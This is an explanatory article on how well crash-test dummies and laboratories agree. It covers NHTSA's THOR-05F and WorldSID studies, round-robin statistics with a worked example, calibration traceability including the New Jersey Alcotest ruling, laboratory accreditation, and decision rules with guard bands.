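The early copies did not agree well enough. In *Status of NHTSA's THOR-05F Evaluation*, Hutter, Millis and colleagues reported 360 tests on three dummies. The highest CV was 27.5% for the face, 14.4% for the upper leg, 12.9% for the abdomen and 12.5% for the ball of the foot. The face contained memory foam, which changed with the number of impacts and the time between them. Peak head acceleration rose from 225 to 357 g over five successive blows to one dummy's face. The engineers also CT-scanned the foam in the three abdomens and found a different pattern of dense material and voids in each, which might explain why the same blow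 produced average forces from 4,130 to 5,482 newtons. Although the drawings could specify the foam's shape, they evidently did not control its density well enough.

The chest was also too fragile. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress, describes damaged parts, broken sensors and lost data in rear-seat tests at 56 km/h. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHTSA redesigned the chest between 2022 and 2024 and then repeated its assessments.

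NHTSA released the new results in November 2025. Its engineers had put three dummies through 15 types of test, with five repeats in each series, and then sent one dummy to three outside laboratories. They ran more than 570 tests altogether. A coefficient of variation (CV) below 5% required no further work. If the CV was between 5% and 10%, the engineers looked for the cause, and if it was above 10%, they thoroughly reviewed the test procedure and inspected the dummies.

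Only two CVs in the summary of results exceeded 10%. One was 13.9%, for the bending moment of a single neck bending backwards. The five readings were 22.9, 19.4, 17.3, 17.5 and 16.4 newton-metres. NHTSA attributed the high CV to the first reading, but the CV is still about 7% without it, and the readings fell almost steadily. The pendulum also slowed less sharply in the last three tests than in the first two, so the impact itself may have been changing.

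The other, 10.6%, came from comparing how far the head rotated at the four laboratories when the neck bent sideways. Calspan, a private laboratory in Buffalo, recorded about 39 degrees, while the other three recorded about 50 degrees with the same neck. NHTSA thought differences in test equipment were the likely cause.

NHTSA kept both sets of results when it set the permitted ranges because the CVs for all the dummies and laboratories combined, 8.9% and 9.6%, were below its 10% limit. In the sideways test, the ten Calspan readings lowered the target to 49.3 degrees, which gave a permitted range of 44.4 to 54.2. Six of the ten readings from another neck, which NHTSA had tested itself, were then too high to pass. Without the Calspan readings, the target would have been about 51.3 degrees and all 50 of the other readings would have passed. It would probably have been better to find out how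 Calspan's equipment differed before setting the range.

The abdomen improved greatly, with the CV for the force of the blow across the three dummies falling from 12.9% to 2.0%. For the face, that CV rose from 6.5% to 9.5% after NHTSA replaced the memory foam with a honeycomb insert. The reported CV for the face fell from 27.5% to 9.5%, but the old figure was for the acceleration of the head, which the new test doesn't include. Force is the only measure the two face tests share. One of the three dummies received noticeably weaker forces than the others in the new test, and four of its five readings were below the range that NHTSA later set.

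NHTSA told Congress that it had identified no concerns about repeatability or reproducibility. This is fair for most of the measurements but rather generous for the face and neck. The engineers deliberately made no adjustments between tests, so laboratories should get better results in ordinary use, when they can tune their equipment or replace a part after a failure. Such adjustments would bring more dummies into range but wouldn't explain why the dummies differed from one another.

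### Not yet a legal instrument

NHTSA cannot yet fail a car based on a test with a THOR dummy. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023) proposed adding the version that represents an average-sized man to Part 572. According to Justia's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration July 9, 2024* (2024), the agency published supplementary documents in July 2024. In early 2026 it was still considering comments. A final rule would only define the dummy. NHTSA planned a separate proposal to amend Standard 208, the frontal-crash standard at issue in 1972, so that it could use the dummy to judge cars.

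The small female version is further behind. NHTSA has published the drawings, manuals and test reports needed to support adding it to Part 572, but in early 2026 it was still working on the injury criteria, which relate a reading on the dummy to a person's risk of injury. Without them, there is no limit for judging the force measured in the dummy's neck, for example. Humanetics' *The Turning Point for Inclusive Automotive Safety* reports that the agency hopes to finish the rules in 2027 or 2028.

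A House committee complained in its report on a spending bill for 2022 that NHTSA had been working on advanced dummies for almost 15 years. Some of that delay comes from meeting the court's demand for comparable results. If NHTSA had put the early small female dummy into Part 572, a carmaker could have challenged a failing result by citing the agency's own figures for the abdomen.

### What a low CV can hide

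A dummy can give the same reading every time because one of its parts has reached the limit of its travel. Rhule and colleagues imagine a rib that can move only 50 mm before it hits a mechanical stop. Any hard enough blow will produce a reading of 50 mm, so the CV will be close to zero. But a severe crash and a much worse one would also produce the same reading, and a carmaker who improved the airbag might see no change. They suggest testing repeatability with a gentler blow that moves the rib about 40 mm, so that the reading can vary.

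The CVs also describe only the dummy's performance under controlled conditions. NHTSA measures repeatability mainly with pendulums, impactors and sleds (seats on rails that reproduce the deceleration of a crash), because no two cars crumple exactly alike. Results from two crash tests of the same car model will therefore usually differ by more than the dummy's CV indicates. A carmaker disputing a narrow failure could accept everything in Part 572 and still argue that the car tested was unusually weak.

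A low CV also doesn't show biofidelity, meaning that a dummy responds like a person. To test for that, researchers subject human cadavers and dummies to the same impacts and compare the responses. NHTSA used to judge the fit by eye, but in 2002 its engineers developed a ranking based on the calculated difference over the course of the impact, with lower scores for a closer match. The ES-2re scored 2.6 overall for its external response, while an older side-impact dummy, the SID-HIII, scored 3.8. The ES-2re was also better at the chest (2.9 against 6.1), but the SID-HIII was much better at the head and neck (1.0 against 3.7). A CV can't help someone choose between them, because the choice depends on which parts of the body matter most in the crash.

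Some faults in a dummy appear only when it is tested in real cars. The ES-2, an earlier version of the side-impact dummy, had a back plate that carried sideways loads in a way that a human back does not. Engineers noticed this only after extensive crash tests with several car models.

NHTSA considers biofidelity when it decides whether to adopt a dummy, but Part 572 does not require a particular level. The Hybrid III small female has its own subpart, and laboratories use it to test whether cars comply with Standard 208. NHTSA's *THOR 5th Percentile Female* rates the Hybrid III's biofidelity as good for the head but poor for the neck, shoulder, chest, abdomen and lower limbs. Two laboratories could therefore get nearly the same chest reading from the Hybrid III, and that reading could still be a poor guide to what the crash would do to a small woman.

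## Round-robin tests: measuring disagreement between laboratories

A dummy's neck can pass its certification test in one laboratory and fail it in another, as Watters, Jenkins and colleagues (2005) reported for the Hybrid III small female dummy in *Hybrid III 5thFemale Neck Test Rotation Measurement*. A round-robin test measures how much competent laboratories usually differ. A statistician then works out how much of the variation arises within laboratories and how much between them.

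Two standards set out the procedure. ASTM, an American standards organisation, first approved its version, E691, in 1979. ASTM (2023) limits the current edition to tests that produce a single number, and requires all ASTM test methods to state their repeatability and reproducibility. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 5725 in 1981 and divided it into parts in 1994. Part 2 covers the basic round robin. Its current edition, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), only corrects typing errors and tidies the subscripts and references of the 2019 edition, so the method has not changed.

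### How a round robin works

1. The organisers write down one test method for every laboratory to follow.
2. They prepare matched samples. With flour they can mix one large batch and divide it. With a crash-test dummy they usually send the same dummy to each laboratory in turn, which avoids differences between copies, but the dummy may wear on the way.
3. Each laboratory repeats the test several times, with the same staff and equipment and within a short period.
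4. A statistician checks for outliers. Cochran's test looks for a laboratory whose repeats scatter much more than everyone else's. Grubbs' test looks for a laboratory whose average is too far from the others.
5. The statistician splits the variance (the square of the standard deviation) into a part within laboratories and a part between them.

The outlier checks need the most care, because dropping a laboratory usually makes the method look more consistent than it is. Statisticians usually look first for a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point. They flag a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and discard an unexplained result only if that chance is below 1%. If a laboratory followed the written method and still got a strange result, the method itself may be at fault, and companies would then face the same problem once it became law.

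Proficiency testing uses a similar exchange of samples to check the laboratories instead of the method.

### A worked example

In this invented example, four laboratories each test the same item three times.

| Laboratory | Results | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98, 100, 102 | 100 | 4 |
| B | 104, 106, 108 | 106 | 4 |
| C | 95, 97, 99 | 97 | 4 |
| D | 101, 103, 105 | 103 | 4 |

Laboratory A's results differ from their average by −2, 0 and 2. The squares add up to 8, and dividing by one less than the number of results gives a variance of 4. The other laboratories have the same variance. The **repeatability variance** is the average of the four:

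s_r² = (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 4 = 4, so s_r = 2.0

The repeatability standard deviation is therefore 2.0. For the variation between laboratories, the statistician starts with the four averages, whose own mean is 101.5:

variance of the averages = (1.5² + 4.5² + 4.5² + 1.5²) ÷ 3 = 15

Some of this would arise even if the laboratories did not really differ, because each average comes from only three scattered results. That part is the repeatability variance divided by the number of repeats, 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33. Subtracting it leaves the between-laboratory variance:

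s_L² = 15 − 1.33 = 13.67

A single result from a laboratory picked at random varies for both reasons, so the **reproducibility variance** is the sum of the two parts:

s_R² = 13.67 + 4 = 17.67, so s_R ≈ 4.2

These standard deviations can be used to calculate how far apart two results should be. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result, and about 95% of normally distributed differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Multiplying 1.96 by √2 gives about 2.8. In 95% of cases, two results from one laboratory should therefore differ by no more than 2.8 × 2.0, or about 5.6, and two results from different laboratories by no more than 2.8 × 4.2, or about 11.8.

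Suppose the legal maximum is 100, the company's laboratory reports 96 and the regulator's reports 104. A difference of 8 is unremarkable between two laboratories, since about 18% of pairs would differ by at least that much on identical items. If one laboratory had produced both results, the same difference would suggest that something had gone wrong. Neither the company nor the regulator can infer from the difference that the other's laboratory was careless, and neither can tell from it which side of 100 the product is really on.

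Repeating the test in the same two laboratories would not help much. If each side reported the average of three results, the limit would fall only from 11.8 to about 10.8, and no number of repeats would bring it below about 10.4. The two sides would do better to involve more laboratories or find out why their own two disagree if they want to settle the dispute.

Four laboratories are also very few. The standard deviation of their averages is 3.9, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 14, so the limit of 11.8 is only a rough guide. Outlier checks are weak too. Grubbs' test divides the largest deviation from the mean by the standard deviation, and with four laboratories the result cannot exceed 1.5. The usual 5% threshold is about 1.48, so the test can detect an outlying laboratory only if the other three agree almost perfectly.

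NHTSA's dummy reports pool all the results and calculate one standard deviation, which in this example would be 3.9 instead of 4.2. This shortcut tends to understate the disagreement because it treats three results from one laboratory as three separate pieces of evidence about how laboratories differ. The error is small here but can be larger with fewer laboratories.

### The neck round robin of 1991–92

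In 1991 and 1992 an SAE task group ran a round robin in which ten dummy calibration laboratories tested the neck of the Hybrid III dummy that represents an average-sized man. They used the Part 572 test that bends the neck forwards, in which a pendulum carrying the head and neck swings into a block of honeycomb. According to the text of the regulation on FindLaw, the head's rotation must peak at between 64 and 78 degrees, 57 to 64 milliseconds after the start. The bending moment must peak at between 65 and 80 pound-feet, also within a set time.

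*Hybrid III Dummy Neck Round-Robin Testing* (1997) reports that the results were sensitive to many features of the test, including the physical characteristics of the apparatus, the speed of the pendulum, and the measurement techniques. The results also depended on how strongly the honeycomb resisted crushing, how technicians mounted it, and how they crushed it slightly before the test.

The task group suggested fuller specifications for the sensitive features, evidently because it thought the regulation left too much open. It also proposed alternatives to the limits on the pendulum's motion and the neck's response. Some features turned out not to matter much, so a regulator can leave those to the laboratory. Many laboratories improved their equipment or procedures as a result.

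During the round robin, the group tried to control as many of the sensitive features as it could. A laboratory that followed only the regulation would control fewer, so results probably differed more between laboratories in ordinary use than in the study.

Disagreement between laboratories matters more when the permitted range is narrow. The range for head rotation is 14 degrees wide. Suppose a neck's average across all laboratories is 71 degrees, exactly in the middle. If the reproducibility standard deviation is 3.6 degrees, that neck will still fail about one test in 20. A neck whose average is nearer the edge of the range will fail more often, depending on which laboratory tests it.

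More than a decade later, laboratories were still getting different results from neck tests, this time on the small female dummy. Watters and colleagues suspected the device that measures rotation. It has two sensors joined by a linkage, one at the base of the neck and one that moves with the head, so its weight may affect the movement it measures. They tested two necks with three versions of the device that differed in design and mass. *Determining the Precision of the Hybrid III Small Female Neck Calibration Laboratory* (Below, Depinet and colleagues, 2007) then applied E691 to the neck test to compare its precision with the permitted ranges. The same research group's *Evaluation of Neck Bracket Angles and Neck Torque Procedures* (2008) examined the angle of the neck bracket and the procedure for setting the neck's torque. The group concluded from its earlier studies that the test procedure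 needed better controls.

NHTSA found similar differences in its 2025 tests of the new small female dummy, the THOR-05F. When the neck bent forwards, the force in it evidently depended much more on the laboratory than on the dummy. The coefficient of variation (CV) for this force averaged 2.6% within a series of repeats and was 2.9% across three dummies in one laboratory, but 9.7% across four laboratories testing the same neck.

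In the same study, one dummy leg passed at one laboratory and failed at another. NHTSA sent the leg to four laboratories, which struck its heel and measured the force in the shin. The permitted range was later set at 1,816 to 2,220 newtons. At NHTSA's laboratory the force averaged 2,050 newtons, and the leg passed all five times. At Calspan the force averaged 1,760 newtons, and the leg failed all five times.

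### WorldSID: three dummies in four laboratories

*WorldSID-50M Repeatability and Reproducibility of Qualification Tests* (Rhule, 2024) describes a more complete comparison, using a side-impact dummy that represents an average-sized man. NHTSA had published an earlier assessment in 2022, but tested the dummy again after changing its chest padding, the position of some sensors and the face of one impactor. NHTSA's research centre and three outside laboratories (Calspan, Humanetics and MGA) each ran five types of impact test five times on each of the same three dummies, making 300 impacts in all.

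Rhule calls the outside laboratories independent, but one of them, Humanetics, manufactured the dummies. It has an interest in the dummies appearing consistent, and its staff probably know better than anyone how to set them up.

Overall agreement was good. For 18 of the 24 measurements, the CV for all dummies and laboratories together was below 5%, and the highest was 7.4%. Rhule also reports a CV for each dummy as a measure of repeatability, but each of these figures combines results from four laboratories. The individual results show how much the laboratories contributed to the variation. The table gives the averages for dummy EF-5470 when the impactor struck its ribs directly, in the order the laboratories tested it.

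| Laboratory | Compression of the second rib | Acceleration low in the spine |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 44.5 mm | 14.3 g |
| Calspan | 43.6 mm | 15.2 g |
| Humanetics | 42.6 mm | 15.7 g |
| MGA | 40.9 mm | 16.3 g |

For the rib, the formulas from the worked example give a repeatability standard deviation of about 0.4 mm and a reproducibility standard deviation of about 1.6 mm. Two results from one laboratory should usually agree to within about 1.1 mm, but two from different laboratories may differ by as much as 4.5 mm. NHTSA set the upper limit for this rib at 44.6 mm. The dummy exceeded it in two of the five tests at NHTSA's own laboratory, by 0.1 and 0.3 mm, and passed all 15 tests elsewhere.

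Some of the difference may come from the dummy changing as it travelled, because both columns move steadily in one direction. The test numbers appear to be dates, which would place NHTSA's tests in November 2022 and MGA's in March 2023. Another dummy, EA-7820, visited the outside laboratories in a different order, and its spine acceleration also rose at every stop, from 13.3 to 16.4 g. However, its rib compression barely changed, and the third dummy showed no such trend. Retesting each dummy at NHTSA's own centre at the end could have separated ageing from laboratory differences.

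Rhule correctly attributes the high CVs for spine acceleration partly to the low average, but that does not explain why the results for EA-7820 stayed within 1 g of one another at each laboratory but rose by 3 g over the tour. NHTSA decided not to set limits for spine acceleration in this test because it believes that a similar test, with the dummy's arm between the impactor and the ribs, is a better way to assess it.

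### Child seats on two kinds of sled

Different laboratories may own different machines. In 2014 NHTSA proposed a side-impact test in which a child seat holding a dummy rides on a sliding bench next to a mock car door. The bench strikes a block of honeycomb at 31.4 ± 0.8 km/h, and its acceleration must stay within set limits. NHTSA developed the test on an acceleration sled in Ohio, which starts at rest and reproduces the crash in reverse. Kettering University repeated it on a deceleration sled, which first brings the seat up to speed.

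*Repeatability and Reproducibility of the FMVSS No. 213 Side Impact Test* (Wietholter and Louden, 2021) compared the results, mostly from three tests of each seat on each sled. These are the CVs for a dummy representing a three-year-old. The head score is calculated from the strength and duration of the head's acceleration.

| Seat and measurement | Acceleration sled | Deceleration sled | Both together |
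|---|---|---|---|
| Evenflo, facing forwards: head score | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Graco, facing forwards: head score | 3.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| Graco, facing backwards: head score | 3.6% | 3.0% | 16.0% |
| Graco, facing backwards: chest compression | 2.5% | 16.1% | 10.5% |

The two sleds agreed well on the forward-facing seats. When the Graco seat faced backwards, the head scores were 616, 621 and 658 on the acceleration sled and 457, 481 and 483 on the deceleration sled, against a proposed limit of 570. A seat that met the head limit in a manufacturer's tests on a deceleration sled would therefore have failed a regulator's tests on an acceleration sled. The Graco seat would have failed on both sleds anyway, because all six chest readings exceeded their limit of 23 mm.

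Pooling the six results gives the combined figure of 16.0%. The formulas from the worked example give about 20%, though even that is a very rough estimate from only two laboratories.

Wietholter and Louden attribute the disagreement to differences in set-up and the small number of tests. The bench started 265 mm from the honeycomb on one sled and 800 mm on the other, which the procedure allowed. As a result, in the forward-facing tests the dummy's head moved about 50 mm before the impact on the acceleration sled and about 95 mm on the deceleration sled. The head also moved differently in the rear-facing tests, which may have affected the scores. But head movement cannot be the whole explanation, because the forward-facing scores agreed despite the difference.

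They also point out that the high figures came from only one seat, but two other rear-facing seats, tested with a dummy of a one-year-old, had combined CVs of 11.1% and 12.8% for the head score. A further rear-facing seat had similar scores on both sleds, with 1,001 on the acceleration sled and 979 and 955 on the other. The evidence suggests that some rear-facing seats are sensitive to the type of sled, but the study is too small to show which ones or why.

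Even the measured speed of the impact depended on which sensor the laboratory used. Three sensors on the same leg of the bench gave average speeds of 31.1, 31.4 and 31.7 km/h on the deceleration sled. The permitted range is only 1.6 km/h wide, so the choice of sensor could decide whether a test counted as valid. Wietholter and Louden suggest that the procedure may need to specify the sensor's type and position. NHTSA adopted a side-impact test for child seats as Standard 213a in June 2022 (Federal Register, 2022).

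### What a round robin cannot show

A round robin cannot detect an error that every laboratory shares, such as one caused by a faulty weight used to calibrate all the town's kitchen scales. Adding 20 to every result in the worked example would leave both standard deviations and both limits unchanged.

ISO 5725 distinguishes **precision**, the agreement between results, from **trueness**, the agreement between their long-run average and an accepted reference value. Part 2 covers precision and Part 4 trueness. A certified weight can provide the reference value for weighing flour, but the only reference for a dummy's neck is NHTSA's average from earlier tests.

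Trying to make laboratories agree can even hide an error they share. If every laboratory used the same rotation sensor for its neck tests, differences between sensors would no longer cause disagreement. But if the sensor's weight slowed the neck, it would do so in every laboratory, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

A round robin also measures only the variation in the samples and laboratories its organisers choose. If Wietholter and Louden had tested only forward-facing seats with the larger dummy, they would have reported excellent agreement between the sleds. Scatter can also change with the size of the reading, so ISO's method includes a way to estimate how precision depends on the average level. A regulator who wants to enforce a limit of 100 needs samples with values near 100, because laboratories that agree closely at 20 may not do so at 100.

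The WorldSID study included three dummies from one manufacturer, so it cannot show how a competitor's copy, or a dummy made with new materials, would behave. Two forces in the pelvis had combined CVs of just over 7%, mainly because one dummy gave higher readings than the other two, and NHTSA could not find the cause. Humanetics has since told the agency that one of the main materials in the pelvis is obsolete and that it will use a replacement. Rhule expects NHTSA will probably have to reassess the pelvis and its permitted ranges.

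## Calibration chains, accredited laboratories and pass marks

To find an error that they all share, laboratories have to compare their instruments with something outside the group. For most physical quantities, the comparison ultimately leads back to a standard kept by a national institute, such as NIST in the United States. NIST describes the usual route for a company that makes or services instruments:

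1. The company sends its reference standard to NIST, which calibrates it and returns it with a report of the results and their uncertainty.
2. The company uses the reference standard to keep a second instrument, the working standard, accurate.
3. It uses the working standard to calibrate its customers' instruments.
4. After a suitable interval, the customers send their instruments back for recalibration.

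A measurement made with a customer's instrument can then be **traceable** to the national standard. The official definition, which NIST has adopted, requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty of the result.

Suppose the three calibrations behind a kitchen scale have standard uncertainties of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 g. If their errors are unrelated, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 0.1² + 0.5² + 2², or about 2.1 g. A long chain therefore loses little accuracy if each calibration is much more accurate than the one below it. But nobody can calculate the combined uncertainty without knowing the uncertainty of the middle calibration, even if that calibration is excellent.

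Traceability is a property of a result, not of an instrument. NIST warns that having an instrument calibrated at NIST is not enough to make its results traceable, because every later comparison also needs a stated uncertainty, a date and details. NIST's *GMP 13 Ensuring Traceability* (2019) adds that a NIST test number is no evidence that another organisation's measurement is traceable. The instrument may have been damaged after NIST calibrated it.

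A crash-test laboratory can trace the acceleration sensor in a dummy's head to a national standard, but not the stiffness of the dummy's neck.

### A missing thermometer reading

In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the Supreme Court of New Jersey barred the state from using thousands of breath tests as evidence because one link in their calibration chain was in doubt. The state had used Draeger's Alcotest machine since 2000. In 2008 the court accepted the machine's readings as evidence of drunk driving, but required the state to recalibrate every machine twice a year.

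To calibrate a machine, a police coordinator heats solutions of known alcohol content to 34 °C, roughly the temperature of human breath, and tests the machine on their vapour. A cooler solution gives off less alcohol, so if the solution is too cool, the coordinator sets the machine to treat a weak vapour as full strength, and the machine later reads drivers' breath too high. Andreas Stolz, the defence's expert, testified that an undetected error of one degree would put readings out by 7%. The court gave the example of a driver at 0.075% whose reading is 0.082%. That is an error of about 9%, but 7% would be enough to raise this driver's reading to the legal limit of 0.08%.

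The procedure therefore required the coordinator to put a NIST-traceable thermometer into each solution, and to stop if the reading was more than 0.2 °C away from 34 °C. In 2016 prosecutors charged one coordinator, Marc Dennis, with skipping this step and falsely certifying that the calibrations were complete. The allegation concerned three machines, but the state counted 20,667 people who had given breath samples on machines Dennis had calibrated. According to an order of the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019), more than 13,000 of those cases had ended in a finding of guilt.

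The state argued that the thermometer was unnecessary because two other probes also measured the temperature, no other state that used the Alcotest required the check, and a bad calibration would escape notice only if ten things went wrong at once. Joseph Lisa, a retired judge whom the court appointed to hear the evidence, rejected this argument and found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. Draeger had made both of the other probes and had calibrated them without an unbroken chain of comparisons or a proper estimate of the uncertainty.

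Thomas Brettell, who designed the procedure and testified for the state, had included the thermometer because it did not come from Draeger. If Draeger's laboratory had a faulty temperature reference, the heater and both probes could all be wrong by the same amount and still agree with one another. A thermometer from another source could reveal the error.

The court adopted Lisa's findings unanimously. It held that readings from a machine calibrated without a NIST-traceable thermometer were inadmissible, and it ordered the state to notify everyone affected. It let pending cases resume, and it relaxed the five-year deadline for reopening old ones because the state had waited about a year to tell defendants. It threw out the conviction of Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty solely because of an Alcotest reading and had since died. In January 2019 the court appointed another retired judge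 to manage the remaining cases, with the power to dismiss them.

Nobody had shown that any particular reading was wrong, and most were probably about right because there were so many other checks. But the state had to prove that the method was reliable, and it could not say how much less reliable the method had become. Stolz explained that every measurement has some uncertainty, and that the problem is not knowing how much. Without a known uncertainty, the court had no principled place to draw a line, and its ruling covered even drivers whose readings were far above the limit. This looks harsh, since a one-degree error could not make a sober driver test as very drunk.

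The court recommended that coordinators write down the thermometer reading in future. A log of past readings could have helped the state show which of Dennis's calibrations were sound, and might have saved many of the cases.

### What an assessor checks

Accreditation is meant to catch this sort of weakness before a dispute. The standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, first published in 1999 and last revised in 2017. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, describes the standard as the requirements a laboratory must meet to show that it runs a quality system, is technically competent and can produce valid results.

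Assessors visit the laboratory, watch staff at work and read the files. They require a laboratory that uses a published standard method to verify that it can carry the method out properly. A laboratory that invents a method, or uses a standard one for a new purpose, has to validate the method, for example by testing a reference material or by varying the conditions slightly to see whether the result changes.

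The laboratory must also decide what competence each job requires and authorise particular people to do it, including those who declare that a product has passed. It must calibrate any equipment that affects the validity of its results, establish traceability and estimate its measurement uncertainty. Its records must be detailed enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original.

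A laboratory cannot assess its own bias by reading its own files, so assessors also look at its scores in proficiency tests. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers of these tests, and a companion standard, ISO 13528, covers the statistics. The usual score is:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ σ

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and σ is the standard deviation the organiser considers acceptable for that test. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. An absolute score above 2 but below 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more requires action.

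The four shops that weighed the cook's flour got 1,003, 996, 1,001 and 1,008 g. If the assigned value is 1,000 g and σ is 3 g, their scores are 1.0, −1.3, 0.3 and 2.7, so the last shop gets a warning. About 5% of ordinary results fall beyond 2 by chance, so one warning is weak evidence of a problem, but the shop should check its scale.

The scores depend heavily on the organiser's choice of σ and assigned value. With a σ of 6 g, the last shop would score 1.3 and face no follow-up. The assigned value may come from a better laboratory or from the participants' own results. In the second case, if every scale reads 20 g high, all the participants will score close to zero. Laboratories may also take more care over a sample they know is a test than over routine work.

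### How a result crosses a border

A regulator cannot easily judge a laboratory in another country, so it relies on the national accreditation bodies, which evaluate one another and sign an arrangement to recognise each other's accreditations. Until recently the arrangement for laboratories belonged to the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Its aim, according to ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), was "accredited once, accepted everywhere", so that companies would not have to retest a product for each new market.

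Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced ILAC and its sister body for certification in January 2026. It promised that existing accreditations would remain valid and advised regulators to prepare to name the new arrangement in their laws (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026). Updating the laws may take a while. In February 2026, the rules of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) still required laboratories to be accredited by a signatory of the ILAC arrangement.

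Under those rules, a toymaker in Vietnam can use a local laboratory to test toys for the American market if the CPSC has accepted that laboratory. Mutual recognition allows the laboratory's report to be accepted abroad, but it does not settle which laboratory is right if an equally well accredited one in another country gets a different result.

### Testing before sale and checking afterwards

The U.S. Code's *Product certification and labeling* requires outside testing before a children's product is sold. The manufacturer must send enough samples to an accredited third-party laboratory and, based on the results, certify that the product meets each children's safety rule that applies to it. For most other consumer products under the commission's rules, the manufacturer can base its certificate on its own tests or a "reasonable testing program".

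The CPSC has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide, according to its *Third Party Testing Guidance*. It accepts each one only for particular rules, so a manufacturer may need one laboratory for lead in paint and another for small parts. The manufacturer must test again if it changes the product in a way that could affect compliance, and periodically if production continues.

The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to please the manufacturer. Congress told the commission to guard against undue influence and to audit laboratories regularly. CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) allows the commission to suspend a laboratory or withdraw its acceptance. A manufacturer may even use a laboratory it owns if the laboratory is "firewalled" from the rest of the business.

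Because outside testing is expensive for small workshops, Congress allowed the commission to set easier testing requirements, or none, for a business that has sales of up to about $1 million a year and makes no more than 7,500 units of a product. These exceptions do not cover the products and hazards that most worried Congress, including lead paint, cribs, pacifiers and small parts.

Carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale, but periodically tests cars and equipment for compliance. The test procedures in its standards govern the agency's own tests, and a carmaker doesn't have to follow them. Open Road Law Blog's *NHTSA Makes a U-Turn on AV Regulation in Latest Notice of Interpretation* (2021) explains that manufacturers have generally been free to rely on simulations or engineering analysis.

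In 2016 NHTSA took a stricter view, telling Google that a company could not validly certify a car unless the agency could verify compliance using the official procedure. This was a problem for driverless cars without brake pedals, because the procedure could require pressing one. NHTSA (2020) withdrew that position and restored the older one.

NHTSA pays independent laboratories to run its compliance tests and gives them detailed instructions. It states that these instructions are not rules and do not limit what a standard requires. A carmaker can therefore argue that a laboratory followed its instructions but departed from the standard.

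The two systems produce different disputes. If the CPSC finds too much lead in a toy, the manufacturer can produce a report from a laboratory that the commission accepted, and the two sides argue over similar measurements. If NHTSA fails a car, the manufacturer may have only a computer model and tests run differently. The agency's measurement is then the only one made by the official procedure, so its quality matters more. But NHTSA does not have to defend the work of hundreds of laboratories it did not hire.

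### A reading of 680 against a limit of 700

Even a traceable result from an accredited laboratory can leave doubt about whether a product complies. Suppose a rule limits a dummy's head score to 700, a laboratory reports 680, and the standard uncertainty is 27. JCGM (2012), in a separate guide on deciding whether products conform, shows how to calculate the chance that the true value is over the limit. The reading is

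(700 − 680) ÷ 27 = 0.74

standard uncertainties below the limit. On a normal curve, about 23% of the area lies more than 0.74 standard deviations above the middle. If the reading is all we know about the car, there is therefore about a 23% chance that it really exceeds 700.

A **decision rule** specifies how to handle that chance. Under simple acceptance, any reading of 700 or less passes, however uncertain the measurement. A regulator might instead require 95% confidence that a car complies, which would lower the pass mark by 1.645 × 27, or about 44, to about 655. The gap between 655 and 700 is a **guard band**.

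The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. JCGM gives the example of speeding tickets. If a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should ignore readings below about 107. For the head score, a regulator that wanted to be 95% sure before failing a car would act only on readings above about 745.

| Decision rule | Highest reading that passes | Worst chance that a car that passed is over 700 | Worst chance that a car that failed is within 700 |
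|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 700 | 50% | 50% |
| Guard band below the limit | 655 | 5% | 95% |
| Guard band above the limit | 745 | 95% | 5% |

The worst cases are readings right at the pass mark. If the guard band is below the limit, a car with a reading of 656 fails although it very probably complies, so the manufacturer bears the risk of error. That risk falls on the car's occupants if the guard band is above the limit, because a car with a reading of 744 passes although it very probably doesn't comply. Metrologists also call simple acceptance "shared risk", because a marginal reading is equally likely to be wrong in either direction.

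JCGM treats the choice between these rules as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong, and no calculation can settle it. It makes sense to favour the accused when issuing a fine and the passenger when approving a new restraint, but a regulator may use the same test for both.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to agree on the decision rule with its customer before testing, unless the regulation or test standard already contains one. ILAC notes that the same reading can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wider one. If a company's laboratory used simple acceptance and the regulator's used the 655 rule, a reading of 680 would pass at the first and fail at the second, even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

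Guard bands also make the outcome depend on the quality of the laboratory. A better laboratory, with a standard uncertainty of 10, could pass readings up to about 683 under the same 95% rule. This rewards a manufacturer for paying for good measurements, but it also rewards a laboratory that understates its uncertainty. The incentive is reversed if a regulator needs 95% confidence to fail a car, because a less precise laboratory would fail fewer of the cars that exceed the limit.

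Some regulators avoid this by fixing the allowance in advance. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency adds a guard band based on the largest uncertainty it accepts, so an athlete faces the same threshold at every laboratory. Other rules cap the uncertainty and then ignore it. For example, the weights inspectors use to check a shop scale generally may not be wrong by more than a third of the error permitted for the scale. Any such allowance for crash tests would have to reflect the variation in results between laboratories as well as within each one.

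### The same reading can support different conclusions

The figure of 23% assumes no prior knowledge of the car, but JCGM also covers the case where there is some. Suppose a carmaker has tested many cars of the same model and found that their true scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 30. A reading of 680 is then probably higher than the car's true score. Combining the reading with the earlier results gives a best estimate of about 644 with a standard uncertainty of about 20, and the chance that this car exceeds 700 falls to about 0.3%.

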